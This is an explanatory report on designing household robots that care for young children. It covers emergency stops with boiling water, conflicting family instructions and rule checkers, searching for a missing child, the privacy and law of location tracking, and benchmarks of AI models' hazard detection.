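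If the grandparent does not come, the robot should stay in the kitchen and tell the parent that the courier will have to wait, because missing a parcel would do little harm.

If the phone rings while the robot is holding a pan of boiling water, stopping immediately would be worse than continuing for a few seconds, because the robot would be left holding the water above a curious child. If stopping meant cutting the power, a robot with legs could fall over and drop the pan.

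A hard stop can also spill the water. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) stopped a robot arm while it was carrying an open cylinder of water 8 cm across. When the software ignored the water's motion, the arm stopped in 0.72 seconds and the surface tilted by 26.4°. When the software accounted for it, the arm took 0.99 seconds to stop and the surface tilted by 5.0°. In a cylinder of radius R, a tilt of β raises the water at the edge by R tan β, which is about 20 mm for the hard stop and 3.5 mm for the gentler one.

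The gentle stop isn't always slower. At another point in the arm's movement, it took 0.68 seconds with a tilt of 5.7°, while the hard stop took 0.70 seconds with a tilt of 8.9°. When the gentle stop takes 0.27 seconds longer, a child walking at 1 m/s gets 27 cm closer, so the robot has to brake earlier or move more slowly to begin with.

The experiment used a fixed arm with no person nearby. Hynninen and Kyrki assume that the arm can move freely in any direction while stopping and that every direction is equally hazardous. A humanoid in a kitchen has less room to move, and splashing a child is far more harmful than splashing a cupboard.

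In a similar thought experiment, Tsai and colleagues rank avoiding the person above limiting the spill. That order is debatable with boiling water, because a slow bump from a padded robot might hurt a child less than a scald would. The robot can usually avoid the choice by walking slowly enough near a child that it can always stop gently in time.

This case also shows a problem with the table of permissions in the section on authority, which lets everyone in the family tell the robot to stop. If the four-year-old shouts "Stop!" while the robot is holding the pan, it should stop walking and then put the pan down safely. If her fingers are caught in its elbow, it must free them first.

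### Replacing, adding, correcting and changing the rules

"Go to the front door" could mean several things, and they differ in what should happen to the pasta.

| Type of change | What the parent might say | What happens to the current task | What the robot must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "Forget the pasta and get the door" | Ends once the pan is down and the hob is off | Remember that the pan is hot |
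| Addition | "Get the door as well" | Pauses, then resumes | Check the kitchen again before resuming |
| Correction | "No, I meant the back door" | Continues with the right door | Undo any mistake, such as leaving the front door unlocked |
| Permanent change | "From now on, answer the door whenever I'm out" | Unaffected unless the parent also wants the door answered now | Check the new rule against all the others |

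If it is unclear whether a new instruction replaces the current task or adds to it, the robot should treat it as an addition, because that keeps the unfinished task on record. The robot can ask what the parent meant once its hands are free.

The robot needs to take as much care when resuming a task as when leaving it. Tsai and colleagues note that an approval given before an interruption may no longer be valid afterwards. For example, pouring boiling water into the sink might be safe when the child is two metres away, but three minutes later she may be standing on a stool beside the sink.

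### Teaching a robot a permanent rule

Unlike a mistake in a single instruction, a mistake in a permanent rule can recur every day. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) studied whether software could help people notice when a new rule clashes with an old one.

They worked in a furnished house near the University of Hertfordshire, with more than 60 sensors on appliances, doors, taps and furniture. The robot was a Care-O-bot 3, a wheeled machine with an arm and a tray. Users taught it through a screen by choosing what it should do and then when it should do it. Each rule had conditions, a list of actions and a priority. When the conditions of several rules were true, the robot followed the rule with the highest priority. If several rules tied for the highest priority, it might follow any of those.

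Let P(b) be the conditions of rule b and π(b) its priority. Rule b₁ overrides rule b₂ if

P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂).

Whenever b₂ can run, b₁ can run too. If b₁ has higher priority, it runs instead, so b₂ never runs. If their priorities are equal, b₁ interferes with b₂, so b₂ might not run.

Suppose a parent has taught the robot to keep the garden door shut if the four-year-old is standing at it. The parent then adds a rule to open the door if the child is standing at it and the grandparent is outside. The simple version of the teaching screen gives all new rules the same priority, so when both rules apply, the robot might open the door or keep it shut. A parent who tried the new rule once and saw the door open would think it worked.

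Twenty people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots before, took part in the study. They played technicians setting up the robot for Ethel, a fictional older woman, from instructions that contained deliberate clashes. For example, when the kettle was on, one rule sent the robot to the kitchen with its tray raised, while another had it ask about tea and go to the sofa. Each participant dealt with one clash with the checker on and another with it off, and half started with it on. The checker displayed the two rules and the conditions they shared, and users could then delete a rule, change it or ignore the warning. With the checker off, they found out about the clash when the robot failed to do what they had taught it.

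Participants rated the system's help in resolving inconsistencies 4.0 out of 5 with the checker and 3.3 without it. They rated its help in understanding how rules interfere 4.45 with the checker and 3.8 without it. Both differences were statistically significant. Overall usability hardly changed, at 80 out of 100 with the checker and 78 without. Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background, but the study included only eight robot programmers and could easily have missed one.

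This is encouraging for families, but the ratings measure what participants thought of the system, not how many clashes they fixed correctly. Each person attended only one session, and none of the rules involved danger to a child.

The checker also compares only the rules' conditions, not their actions, so it can miss conflicts that matter for child safety. For example, a robot might have the rules "if the smoke alarm sounds, open the garden door" and "if the four-year-old is at the garden door, keep it shut". Both rules can apply at once, but the checker would give no warning because neither set of conditions contains the other. Model checking, an automatic search through every state of a mathematical model of the system, could find such a conflict. Koay and colleagues chose the simpler check because they thought a model checker's output would be hard to explain to users. Their check also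 takes less than a second.

### Letting the robot revise its own norms

A robot could also change its norms by learning from the people it meets. *SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes control software designed to do this. Many social norms contain vague terms, such as an "adequate" distance from someone during a conversation. The software handles them with fuzzy logic, in which a value can partly belong to several categories. For instance, two metres might count as "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "low" to a degree of 0.5. The robot can adjust what such words mean as it learns, and it checks whether an action suits the social situation before carrying it out.

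People enjoyed talking to a small Nao robot more, and trusted it more, when it ran SONAR than when it had no social awareness. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested norm learning only in computer simulations, where the software picked up suitable behaviour from relatively little data.

This approach suits manners, such as how close to stand to a visitor, but it could gradually weaken a safety rule. If a family lets a toddler play a little nearer the cooker each week and nothing happens, the robot could learn to treat 30 cm as a safe distance. A run of evenings without an accident is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a burn were 3% an evening, the family would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 evenings without one. A robot might reasonably become more cautious by itself, but a person should decide whether it becomes less cautious.

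### Who may lift a restriction

Most vision-language-action models take a single instruction, which doesn't mark a parent's restriction as more binding than a visitor's request. Tsai and colleagues propose giving the model two separate inputs, one for the task and one for what the robot must protect. A check outside the model would control who may change the second input. If a guest asked for something from a room that the owner had closed, the robot would treat this as a request and keep the restriction in place. A warning label could alert the robot to a hazard but could not change its rules. Tsai and colleagues leave open whether a model would keep the two inputs separate after further training or when instructions conflict.

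Under their proposal, a restriction ends when evidence shows that it no longer applies or when an authorised person changes it. For child safety, which of these can end a restriction should depend on why it exists. A parent who has decided that a child should stay indoors can withdraw that instruction by phone. But if the robot is keeping the child away from a hot pan, the restriction should end only when there is evidence that the pan has cooled. A parent at work should not be able to end this restriction, but a grandparent standing beside the pan can report that it is cold.

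The grandparent also needs a way to make narrow exceptions, such as taking the four-year-old into the garden for ten minutes. The exception should end when they come back in, and the robot should tell the parent about it. Neither child should be able to lift a restriction, though either can report a danger that justifies a new one.

Some standing instructions include the condition that ends them, such as "keep her indoors until I'm back". The robot should see and recognise the parent before it treats this instruction as ended. The sound of the front door is poor evidence that the parent has returned, because a neighbour with a key might have opened it.

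### Confirming the change

The robot can usually follow a new instruction at once if it gives the child more protection and does not cancel the rule about getting out in a fire. If the new instruction gives her less protection, the robot should confirm it before acting on it.

The robot should confirm a change by repeating it with its limits, for example, "She can go out while Grandpa is in the garden, but only today." Saying "OK" would show only that the robot heard something. For a permanent rule, it should also ask about a likely case that the wording does not settle, such as an open gate. The family can then test the rule, as Koay and colleagues' participants did when they rang the doorbell to see whether the robot announced it. The robot should save this full procedure for changes that reduce a child's protection, because parents who had to confirm every chore this way would soon say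 yes without listening.

Other people may also need to know about the change. The grandparent did not hear the original instruction and may not know about it. If the parent tells the robot to stop watching the four-year-old because the grandparent will do it, the robot should check with the grandparent. Until the grandparent agrees, the robot should keep watching the child and tell the parent that nobody has taken over.

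## Should the robot find a missing child by tracking?

Even a robot that keeps watching until somebody takes over will sometimes lose sight of the child. Suppose the example household has a swimming pool at the end of the garden. The grandparent looks up from a book, cannot see the four-year-old and asks the robot where she is. The robot could search the rooms, check its camera recordings or request a location from a device she is wearing. It might already have her location because it has followed her all day. Every method except the room search counts as tracking, which means following a person's location through cameras, a phone or a worn device, continuously or on demand.

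The faster methods tend to need more information about the child before she goes missing. A room search needs only a map and a way to recognise her, while continuous tracking needs a record of her whole day.

### Four ways to find a child

A robot searches rooms by driving from place to place and looking. Volkhardt and Gross (2013), in *Finding People in Apartments with a Mobile Robot*, point out that a robot's field of view is limited, so a person can leave its view just by walking into the next room.

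A robot can find a person faster if it knows their plans. In *MLLM-Search* (Fung, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an AI model that reads maps and images chose where a robot should look for a particular adult. The model scored each area by how likely the person was to be there, how close it was and how recently the robot had searched it. In a simulated hospital and office, the robot found the person every time if it had their full schedule, taking 8 to 9 minutes on average. With no schedule, it succeeded in 80% of searches and took 14 to 16 minutes, while two older planning methods succeeded in 30–50%. Each percentage comes from only ten searches. In a single trial in a real university building, the robot took 6.4 minutes to find a student who had moved to another room.

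A house is much smaller than a hospital, but a four-year-old has no schedule and can be hidden behind a sofa. The camera in the real trial was also 1.2 metres above the floor, higher than the top of her head.

*Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, by Lee, Atrash and colleagues, describes a prototype of Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot. Whenever the prototype was alone, it searched for people until it found someone or had visited every room. Amazon employees who had it at home called this disruptive and excessive. The next version visited at most three rooms and then stayed in the last one. That limit is sensible for a companion robot, but a search for a missing child can't stop after three rooms, and two of the homes in the study had nine. The robot needs a separate emergency search, which may also have to include bathrooms and other rooms it normally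 stays out of.

The robot also has to recognise the child. *A Robot-Assisted Missing Child Search Approach*, by Alqaddoumi, Mulinti and colleagues, describes a prototype that roams an area and compares every face it sees with stored photographs of the missing child. When it finds a match, it sounds an alarm, sends a message and follows the child. The project is still at an early stage, and the method needs a visible face, so it could not identify a child asleep under a blanket. In a family home, the robot could often skip face matching and report any small person it finds, because there are only two children.

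Checking stored camera sightings is quicker. The robot, or fixed cameras in the house, can log when and where they last recognised each person. The last sighting might be "in the kitchen, two minutes ago", but a child walking at 1 m/s can cover 120 metres in that time. The log may also have very little in it. In five homes, Astro detected somebody for only 7–25% of the time that people said they were at home, even after Lee and colleagues had improved this from 4–19%. A log of one particular child would have even more gaps. In one home the robot's charger was in a hallway, and it treated people walking past as company and stayed where it was. A robot would make the same mistake if it counted a passing child as one it was watching.

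The robot can also find the child by requesting the location of a device she carries. Sharkey and Sharkey's *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* describes some early childcare robots that worked this way. Children wore an ultrasonic sensor for one robot, PaPeRo, and a radio tag for another, and some of these robots could alert an adult if a child left a preset area. This method fails if the child has taken off the coat with the tag in its pocket, or if the battery is flat. Satellite positioning is poor indoors and may not distinguish her bedroom from the kitchen below it. However, if the device sends its location only on request, nobody has to store her movements beforehand.

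Continuous tracking combines these sensors to keep a current estimate of the child's location. It has the same blind spots as the sensors, and a mistake may be harder to notice. If the app shows the child in the bedroom, the grandparent may not think to check the pool. Tracking also produces a lot of data. Recording one location every ten seconds for 12 waking hours adds up to 4,320 locations a day, or about 1.6 million a year.

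### Which place to search first

Suppose the robot has narrowed the search to three places. The numbers in this table are invented. "Danger" is how much worse a minute's delay would be in each place than in the bedrooms.

| Place | Chance she is there | Search time | Danger | Chance ÷ time | Chance × danger ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 0.60 | 2 min | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Garden | 0.30 | 3 min | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
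| Pool | 0.10 | 1 min | 20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

*Anytime Metaheuristic Framework for Global Route Optimization in Expected-Time Mobile Search* (2025) distinguishes two aims for a search. Worst-case search covers everywhere as quickly as possible, regardless of where the target is likely to be. Expected-time search minimises the average time to find the target by visiting likely places early, though covering everywhere may then take longer.

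Let pᵢ be the chance that she is in place i, and Tᵢ the time at which the robot finishes searching it. If the robot finds her only at the end of each search, the average time is Σ pᵢTᵢ. To see which order is best, take two places, A and B, that are next to each other in the order. Searching A first delays finding her in B by A's search time, tA, which adds pB·tA to the average. Searching B first adds pA·tB. It is therefore better to start with A when pB·tA < pA·tB, or

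pA/tA > pB/tB.

So the robot should search places in order of probability divided by search time, highest first. The bedrooms come first, and the garden and pool tie for second. If the robot searches the garden second, the average time to find the child is 0.60 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.10 × 6 = 3.3 minutes. The average is the same if it searches the pool second.

Minimising the average search time treats a minute in a bedroom as equal to a minute in a pool. To account for danger, the robot can instead minimise Σ pᵢdᵢTᵢ, where dᵢ is the danger at place i. By the same argument, it should then search places in order of pᵢdᵢ/tᵢ, highest first. The pool moves from joint last to first, followed by the bedrooms and then the garden. The average search now takes 3.7 minutes, 24 seconds longer than before, but if the child is at the pool, the robot gets there after one minute instead of three or six.

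We can't know exactly how much more dangerous a pool is than a bedroom, but the robot should check the pool first if it is more than 3 times as dangerous. If it is 20 times as dangerous, the pool comes first unless the chance that she is there is below about 1.6%, assuming the bedrooms stay twice as likely as the garden. The scoring system that Fung and colleagues used had no term for danger. They tested it on errands such as taking lunch to a student or supplies to a doctor, so anyone adapting such a system for children would need to add one.

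The example household also has two searchers. The grandparent should go straight to the pool while the robot checks the bedrooms, since an adult can pull a child out of the water and a robot probably can't.

The simple rule leaves out travel time between places. Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024) say in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* that including uneven travel times is crucial for search and rescue but makes the problem much harder. Suppose the pool is beside the garden, and each is a minute from the house. The best order by danger becomes pool, garden, bedrooms, because the robot is already outside when it finishes at the pool. With three places, the robot can compare all six orders.

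A robot can also look in the right room and miss her. *RPF-Search* (2025), a method for robots that have lost the person they were following, balances searching a room thoroughly against moving on, because furniture may hide the person even from a good viewpoint. Suppose our robot notices the child 80% of the time when she is in the room it is searching. If it searches the bedrooms first and finds nobody, the chance that she is there falls from 60% to 23%, and the chance that she is at the pool rises from 10% to 19%. The robot may need to search the bedrooms again later.

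The child may also have moved. Bayoumi, Karkowski and Bennewitz (2019) handle this by sending the robot to a place that covers most of the person's likely routes. In a home, that might be the hallway between the bedrooms and the garden door, where the robot could block her way out or call the grandparent.

### When to raise the alarm

A child who is out of view is usually in the next room. Bayes' rule shows how much a robot should read into not seeing her:

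P(missing | not seen) = P(not seen | missing) × P(missing) ÷ P(not seen).

Here "missing" means that she has left the house without an adult knowing. Suppose the chance of this at a typical moment is 1 in 1,000, and that the robot has her in view 15% of the time when she is at home, which is within Astro's range for seeing anyone at all. The chance that she is missing, given that the robot can't see her, is

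0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.85) ≈ 0.0012.

That is about 1 in 850, hardly more than before the robot looked. An alarm at this point would nearly always be false, and the family would soon turn it off.

A failed search is much better evidence. If a full search of the house finds her 90% of the time when she is there, then finding nobody raises the chance that she is missing to about 1%. If the robot also finds the garden door open, the chance rises to about one in three, assuming the door is open half the time when she has gone out alone but only 1% of the time otherwise.

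The robot can use the cut-off from the section on refusing instructions to decide when to call someone. It should raise the alarm when the probability that an alarm is needed is above C/(H + C), where H is the harm of raising it too late and C is the harm of a false alarm. With an invented H of 1,000, C might be 5 for interrupting the grandparent and 100 for calling out the emergency services. The robot should then ask the grandparent when the probability is above 0.5%, and call the emergency services when it is above about 9%. If the only evidence is that the child is out of view, the robot looks for her quietly. If it can't find her, it asks the grandparent. If the door is open as well, an adult should call the emergency services, and the robot should do so if no adult answers.

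The robot should not work through these steps in a fixed order. An open garden door by itself raises the chance from 0.12% to about 5.6%, which is high enough that the robot should call the grandparent before searching any bedrooms. If the robot sees the child in the water, it should shout for help and call the emergency services without calculating anything.

These probabilities also depend on who is asking. When the grandparent says, "I can't find her," somebody has already looked, so the robot should start from a much higher probability than 1 in 1,000. A second search adds little evidence if the robot would miss the same hiding place again.

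### What tracking would add

The case for tracking is that it is fast, and a small child can drown in minutes. On the invented numbers, a good tracker would find the child an average of about three and a half minutes sooner than a search that checks the most dangerous places first. If she is at the pool, it would save only about one minute, because that search begins there.

Noticing sooner that the child has gone would save more time than searching faster. If nobody notices for ten minutes, even a perfect search order is of little use. There is therefore a strong case for an alert when she steps outside. A robot that tracks her continuously could give the grandparent that warning, but so could a sensor on the garden door or the pool gate, without recording where she spends the rest of the day. A locked gate would keep her out of the pool even if the robot's battery was flat.

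Tracking is most useful once a child has left the property. If she walks at 1 m/s in an unknown direction, she could be anywhere within 300 metres after five minutes and within 600 metres after ten, which quadruples the area to search. A household robot can't search a neighbourhood, so a worn device might be the only quick way to find her. If the device was switched on and still with her, one location reading at the start of the search would be enough, so it would not need to have tracked her all day.

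### What tracking could cost a child

Sharkey and Sharkey accept baby alarms and note that parents often film their young children. They distinguish this from an adult secretly recording a child who thinks she is alone and is confiding in her robot friend. Storage is now so cheap, they write, that a robot could record an entire childhood. They ask who would have access to the recordings, and whether the child could destroy them when older. A record of locations reveals less than video, but it would still show whose house she visits and which parent she stays with.

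How much tracking limits a child's independence depends on her age. A four-year-old isn't allowed out alone, so tracking hardly limits her. A ten-year-old may be starting to walk to a friend's house, partly to learn to judge traffic and get home on time. If her parent can watch her whole route and phone whenever she takes a detour, she gets less of that practice. She may also leave her phone at the friend's house when she wants to go somewhere else, which would make it useless in an emergency.

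Tracking can also put the child in danger. After a separation, a relative who still knows the password could use the robot to find the child, and through her the other parent. An intruder who broke into the account could learn when she was at home without an adult. Never collecting the data prevents such leaks more reliably than a password, which someone could steal or misuse.

Some people worry that constant tracking normalises surveillance, so that children later accept it from a partner or an employer. This is plausible, but it is the weakest of the objections, because showing it would require following children into adulthood. It is easier to show that monitoring spreads to other people. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a trial in Seoul of a robot that patrolled school playgrounds looking for possible paedophiles. It alerted teachers to anyone above a certain height, which made every adult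 a suspect. A home robot that logs where the four-year-old is will similarly pick up her siblings, grandparents and visiting friends.

### What families say about monitoring

Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot’s*, asked families what a robot should be allowed to collect and share. They ran workshops at a science museum and analysed the answers of six parent-child pairs, with children aged 7 to 11. Parent and child first answered separately whether it was okay for Haru, a tabletop robot, to do things such as remember a favourite cookie or tell a teacher which sums a boy had got wrong. Each pair then agreed on joint answers to the same questions.

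The children said yes more often than their parents. Before they talked, parents and children agreed on about half the questions on average, though one pair agreed on 80%. Their joint answers were generally closer to the parent's original answers. Parents gave way more readily on homework and tidying up, which they saw as the child's business. All the families refused to let the robot tell a toy company that a child wanted a purple toy car.

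Several parents objected to a robot that tells on people. When one girl said it was fine for Haru to report that a child had eaten an extra cookie, her mother disagreed, because she wanted to hear the truth from her daughter. Another mother and her son argued about whether the robot should see the kitchen. He thought it might catch a "bad guy" sneaking in, but she didn't want it to see her walk in naked. They put their stamp between yes and no, then changed it to no after reading how the robot's camera would work. Other families also used "maybe" when they were unsure or couldn't agree, which suggests that a single on/off switch for monitoring would not match how families think about it.

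None of the study's questions was about finding a child. The closest was whether Haru could listen for a brother coming down the hall, so the study doesn't show how these families would feel about tracking in an emergency. Their dislike of telling tales does suggest a distinction, though: any parent would want to be told "She's by the pool", but "She spent the afternoon in her brother's room" is closer to telling tales about the cookie.

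A separate study, *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2026), came closer to the question. The researchers first tried out robots in six family homes, then invited 20 other families with children aged 5 to 12 to a laboratory, where family members split up between two rooms. Half the families could make video calls through a mobile robot. For the other half, the robot filmed 30-second clips and shared them. The researchers secretly controlled the robot.

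The robot was meant to help families feel close, but 14 of the 20 families talked about using it for monitoring or supervision, and some compared it to a security camera or a baby monitor. The 14 included all ten families who received clips and four of the ten who made calls. Eight families mentioned privacy, and eight mentioned emergencies, such as alerting a parent to a distressed child. Eleven said they had more control when the robot acted only on request.

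Younger children were more likely to play with the robot or treat it as a stand-in for their parent, while older ones seemed more sensitive to being filmed without being asked. Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues therefore recommend that a family robot start out more protective and allow more privacy and independence as the child grows. They also propose "negotiated visibility", in which parents and children decide together what the robot can show, when and to whom, and the child can pause or decline. The recommendations are based on short sessions with mostly white, fairly wealthy families, and the study did not test a robot that changed its role over several years.

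In the laboratory sessions, some of the children tried to play hide-and-seek with the robot. During a search, a four-year-old who hears it calling her name may stay quiet because she thinks the game has started. A parent could teach her a phrase that means the game is over, and the robot should use it in every real search.

### The law on children's location

American law focuses on what companies do with the data. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA), a company that provides online services for children must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information, including precise location, from a child under 13. According to Perkins Coie's *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*, the US government accused the robot toy maker Apitor Technology of breaking the rule in a complaint dated 2 September 2025. The FTC, which enforces the rule,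 says Apitor's Android app would not connect to the toy unless the user turned on location sharing. Another company's software in the app allegedly sent children's precise location to servers in China without their parents' knowledge and let that company use it for any purpose, including advertising.

Apitor agreed to a proposed settlement with a $500,000 penalty, suspended because the company could not pay. It must delete the data unless it notifies the parents and they consent, and it must make sure that other companies' software in its app follows the rule. A robot maker that builds in another company's mapping or notification software would face the same risk.

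The FTC amended COPPA in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies need separate consent to pass a child's information to another company, unless the service depends on it, and they may not keep the information indefinitely. The amended rule also covers biometric identifiers such as faceprints and voiceprints, which a robot might use to recognise the child. The rule applies to services aimed at children and to companies that know they are collecting information from a child under 13. A general household robot might not count as a service aimed at children, but a company whose app asks parents to set up a profile for their four-year-old would have trouble claiming it didn't know a young child was using the robot.

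In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the location data of people of any age. A company needs a legal basis to use the data, must collect no more than its stated purpose requires and must delete it when that purpose ends. If the company relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child under 16, a parent has to give that consent, though some countries set the age limit as low as 13. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so a parent who checks a location on the robot's own screen is probably exempt, but a company that stores the location on its servers is not.

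COPPA and the GDPR do little to stop a parent from watching a ten-year-old all day. The UK's Children's Code, which the country's data-protection regulator wrote for online services that under-18s are likely to use, comes closer. Under the code, services should keep location tracking off by default unless there is a compelling reason not to, and show the child an obvious sign when it is on. Settings that let other people see the child's location should switch off again after each session. A parent can still track the child, but the service should make it obvious to the child when this is happening.

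### Access only in an emergency

A family could allow the robot to find a child's location only in an emergency. How well this protects her privacy depends on the method. A tag that transmits only when the robot queries it creates no location history. Stored camera sightings are useful only if the cameras were recording before the emergency, so the family's rule would limit who can see the sightings but not their collection. As a compromise, the robot could keep only the last 30 minutes of sightings in its own memory, continually overwriting older ones. The grandparent could still learn that the child was in the kitchen two minutes ago, but nobody could look up where she was last Tuesday.

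The trigger for tracking has to be hard to fake. If saying "she's missing" is enough, a relative who wants to find the child will say it. The robot should normally search quickly and ask the adults at home before it queries the tag. It can skip these steps when it has seen direct evidence of danger, such as an open pool gate. These exceptions need careful wording, like those in the section on rules with exceptions, because an overly strict condition could delay a real search.

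The parent should decide in advance who can authorise a query. In the example household, the parent and the grandparent should each be able to do so alone, since the other may be in a meeting. If neither answers and the robot has strong evidence that the child has left, it should query the tag on its own and send the location to both. The robot should be more suspicious of a request from outside the home than of one from the grandparent in the kitchen, and it can check the outside request by asking whoever is in the house. After a separation, the parent who leaves must be able to remove the tag and cut off the other's access, unless a court has decided otherwise.

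The ten-year-old should know about the arrangement before anyone uses it, and should get a message each time someone does. The robot shouldn't have to wait for a reply, since a child in trouble may be unable to answer. If someone has abducted her, a loud announcement could alert the abductor, so the robot may need to delay the message, but only until she is safe. For the four-year-old, a spoken explanation afterwards is enough, such as "Grandpa asked me to find you because he was worried."

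A log should record every query, including who asked, when and why. The parent and grandparent should both be able to read it, but neither should be able to edit it. The log makes repeated misuse visible to the other adult, though it won't stop a determined stalker. The ten-year-old should be able to read the entries about herself. If they show that her parent looked for her every afternoon, the family is no longer using the system only for emergencies.

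The location should be deleted soon after an adult has found the child, perhaps within a day, unless the police need it. The log entry can be kept without the location for several months, long enough for someone to notice a pattern.

With these limits, a tag that answers only in an emergency seems reasonable for the four-year-old, along with a locked pool gate and an alarm on the garden door. Continuous tracking is hard to justify even at her age, because the alarm and the tag provide most of the benefit. For the ten-year-old, the parent should discuss the tag with her first and reconsider it as she gets older. A child whose condition makes her likely to wander off may need more protection for longer.

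## How well do current AI models judge danger and conflict in a home?

So far, the robot in the example household has usually noticed the open gate, the hot pan or the child at the door. Five recent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) measure parts of that ability. They use simulated rooms, generated pictures and video, or edited photographs, and none tests a real robot in a home. HomeSafeBench has a model search a room for hazards, while the similarly named HomeSafe-Bench has it watch videos of a robot and spot unsafe actions.

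### Finding hazards in a room

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) places a vision-language model in a simulated room, where it can walk, turn, and look up or down. The model sees only a first-person camera view and has 20 steps to report every hazard. The 1,000 tasks contain one to five hazards each, 3,000 in total. The hazards are of five types: fire, electric shock, falling objects, things to trip over and dangers to children.

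A report counts as correct only if the model names the right type of hazard and the right objects. Recall is the share of hazards that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The main score, F1, combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In a 2026 revision of the paper, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored 34.7%, the highest of the existing models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 30.8%. A person who did 50 of the tasks under the same rules scored 98%.

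The models did especially badly on dangers to children, which in this test are harmful objects within a child's reach, such as a knife on a coffee table. GPT-5.5 found about 45 of the 305 child hazards (14.8%). Only 9.4% of its child-hazard reports were correct, which implies about 435 false ones. The person found every child hazard in the sample and reported no false ones.

Yao and colleagues built those 305 hazards from only 13 distinct cases, each used about 23 times on average. A model that always recognised two of the cases and never the other 11 would score about 15%, so the result is a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 would do with dangers outside the 13. Some of the reports scored as wrong may also have been reasonable, because a real danger already in the simulated room would count as a false alarm if it was not on the scoring list.

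The models tended to report the obvious hazards near the starting point and then make little progress. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot. When Yao and colleagues stopped it from walking, its score fell only from 30.8% to 28.4%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at recognising hazards. They had also used GPT-5.5 to choose the hazards for the test, and it had approved each one after seeing up to ten views of it and a note saying what the hazard was supposed to be. GPT-5.5 could therefore confirm these hazards when told what they were, but it found fewer than a third of them by itself. This suggests that a home robot may do better with specific checks, such as whether the garden door is shut, than with a general order to look for danger.

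Training helps too. Yao and colleagues trained a small open model on 3,158 example inspections, with written reasoning about when to explore and when to take a closer look. Its score in rooms it had not seen rose from 18.7% to 45.3%, but it still missed about three-quarters of the child hazards.

### Judging an ordinary request

*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices when something in the room makes an ordinary request dangerous. For example, microwaving food is fine in a ceramic bowl but dangerous in a metal one. The model receives an instruction and a photograph of a real room, which an image editor has altered to include a hazard or a harmless equivalent. The test has 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones. It is also named HomeSafe-Bench, but is unrelated to the set of robot videos with that name.

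The same researchers also trained a safety checker, HomeGuard. It marks the objects the robot will handle, then anything nearby that could make the task dangerous, before deciding whether the request is safe. The larger version flagged 91% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87% of the unsafe scenes and 25% of the safe ones, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini flagged 88% and 55%. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that has a model check each action before the robot takes it, flagged 44% and 15%.

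Most requests in a home are safe, which affects what these rates mean there. The table applies the rates to a hypothetical family that makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

| Checker | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 100 | 0 | No warnings |
| ThinkSafe | 44 | 56 | 1,514 | 2.8% |
| HomeGuard, larger version | 91 | 9 | 1,301 | 6.5% |
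| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 13 | 2,498 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88 | 12 | 5,460 | 1.6% |
| Always warns | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

At 20 requests a day, the family would take 500 days to make 10,000 requests. Gemini 3 Pro would raise about five false alarms a day, and HomeGuard two or three. HomeGuard would still miss a danger about once every eight weeks. The real number of false alarms may be lower, because the safe scenes in the test closely resemble unsafe ones, while most requests at home are more clearly harmless.

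How many false alarms a family can accept depends on what the robot does after each one. Taking a second look into the bowl 1,301 times would be little trouble, but a parent who is phoned at work every time will soon stop answering.

A model can also give a correct warning for the wrong reason. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87% of the unsafe scenes but described the actual danger in only 61%, according to the AI model that marked the answers. HomeGuard described the danger correctly in 75% and GPT-4o-mini in 39%. A robot that misidentifies the danger might move the wrong object out of the way and then carry on.

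As in HomeSafeBench, directing a model to the right places made a large difference. When Lu and colleagues gave a small untrained model the positions of the important objects, it flagged 85% of the unsafe scenes, up from 67%. When they trained a version of HomeGuard without rewarding it for locating those objects, it caught 91% of the dangers but wrongly flagged 42% of the safe scenes.

Lu and colleagues then gave HomeGuard's warnings to a model that was planning household tasks in a simulator, and the share of tasks the model completed safely rose from 30% to 46%. They have not yet tried HomeGuard on a physical robot. It judges single images, so it cannot follow a moving child.

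### Spotting an unsafe action in time

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests when models warn of danger, using 438 videos of robots doing something unsafe, some from a simulator and others from an AI video generator. People marked when each robot began to move towards danger, when harm became hard to avoid and when it happened. A warning earns 100 points if it comes after the first of these moments and at least 0.2 seconds before the second. The published totals are consistent with 50 or 25 points for later warnings and none for those that come too early or after the harm.

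The best model, the open InternVL3.5-8B, averaged 28.4 points. It warned at the right time in 22% of the videos and too early in 54%. GPT-5.1 averaged 21.1 points, warning at the right time in 14% of the videos and too early in 38%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 warned in 94% of the videos, but it warned too early in 67% of all videos and at the right time in only 15%.

Every video shows a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often a model would interrupt a robot that was doing nothing wrong. The early warnings suggest it would do so often. It is debatable whether some of those warnings were early, because annotators differed by an average of 1.09 seconds on when the movement towards danger began. Pu and colleagues had 238 of the videos marked again to settle disagreements.

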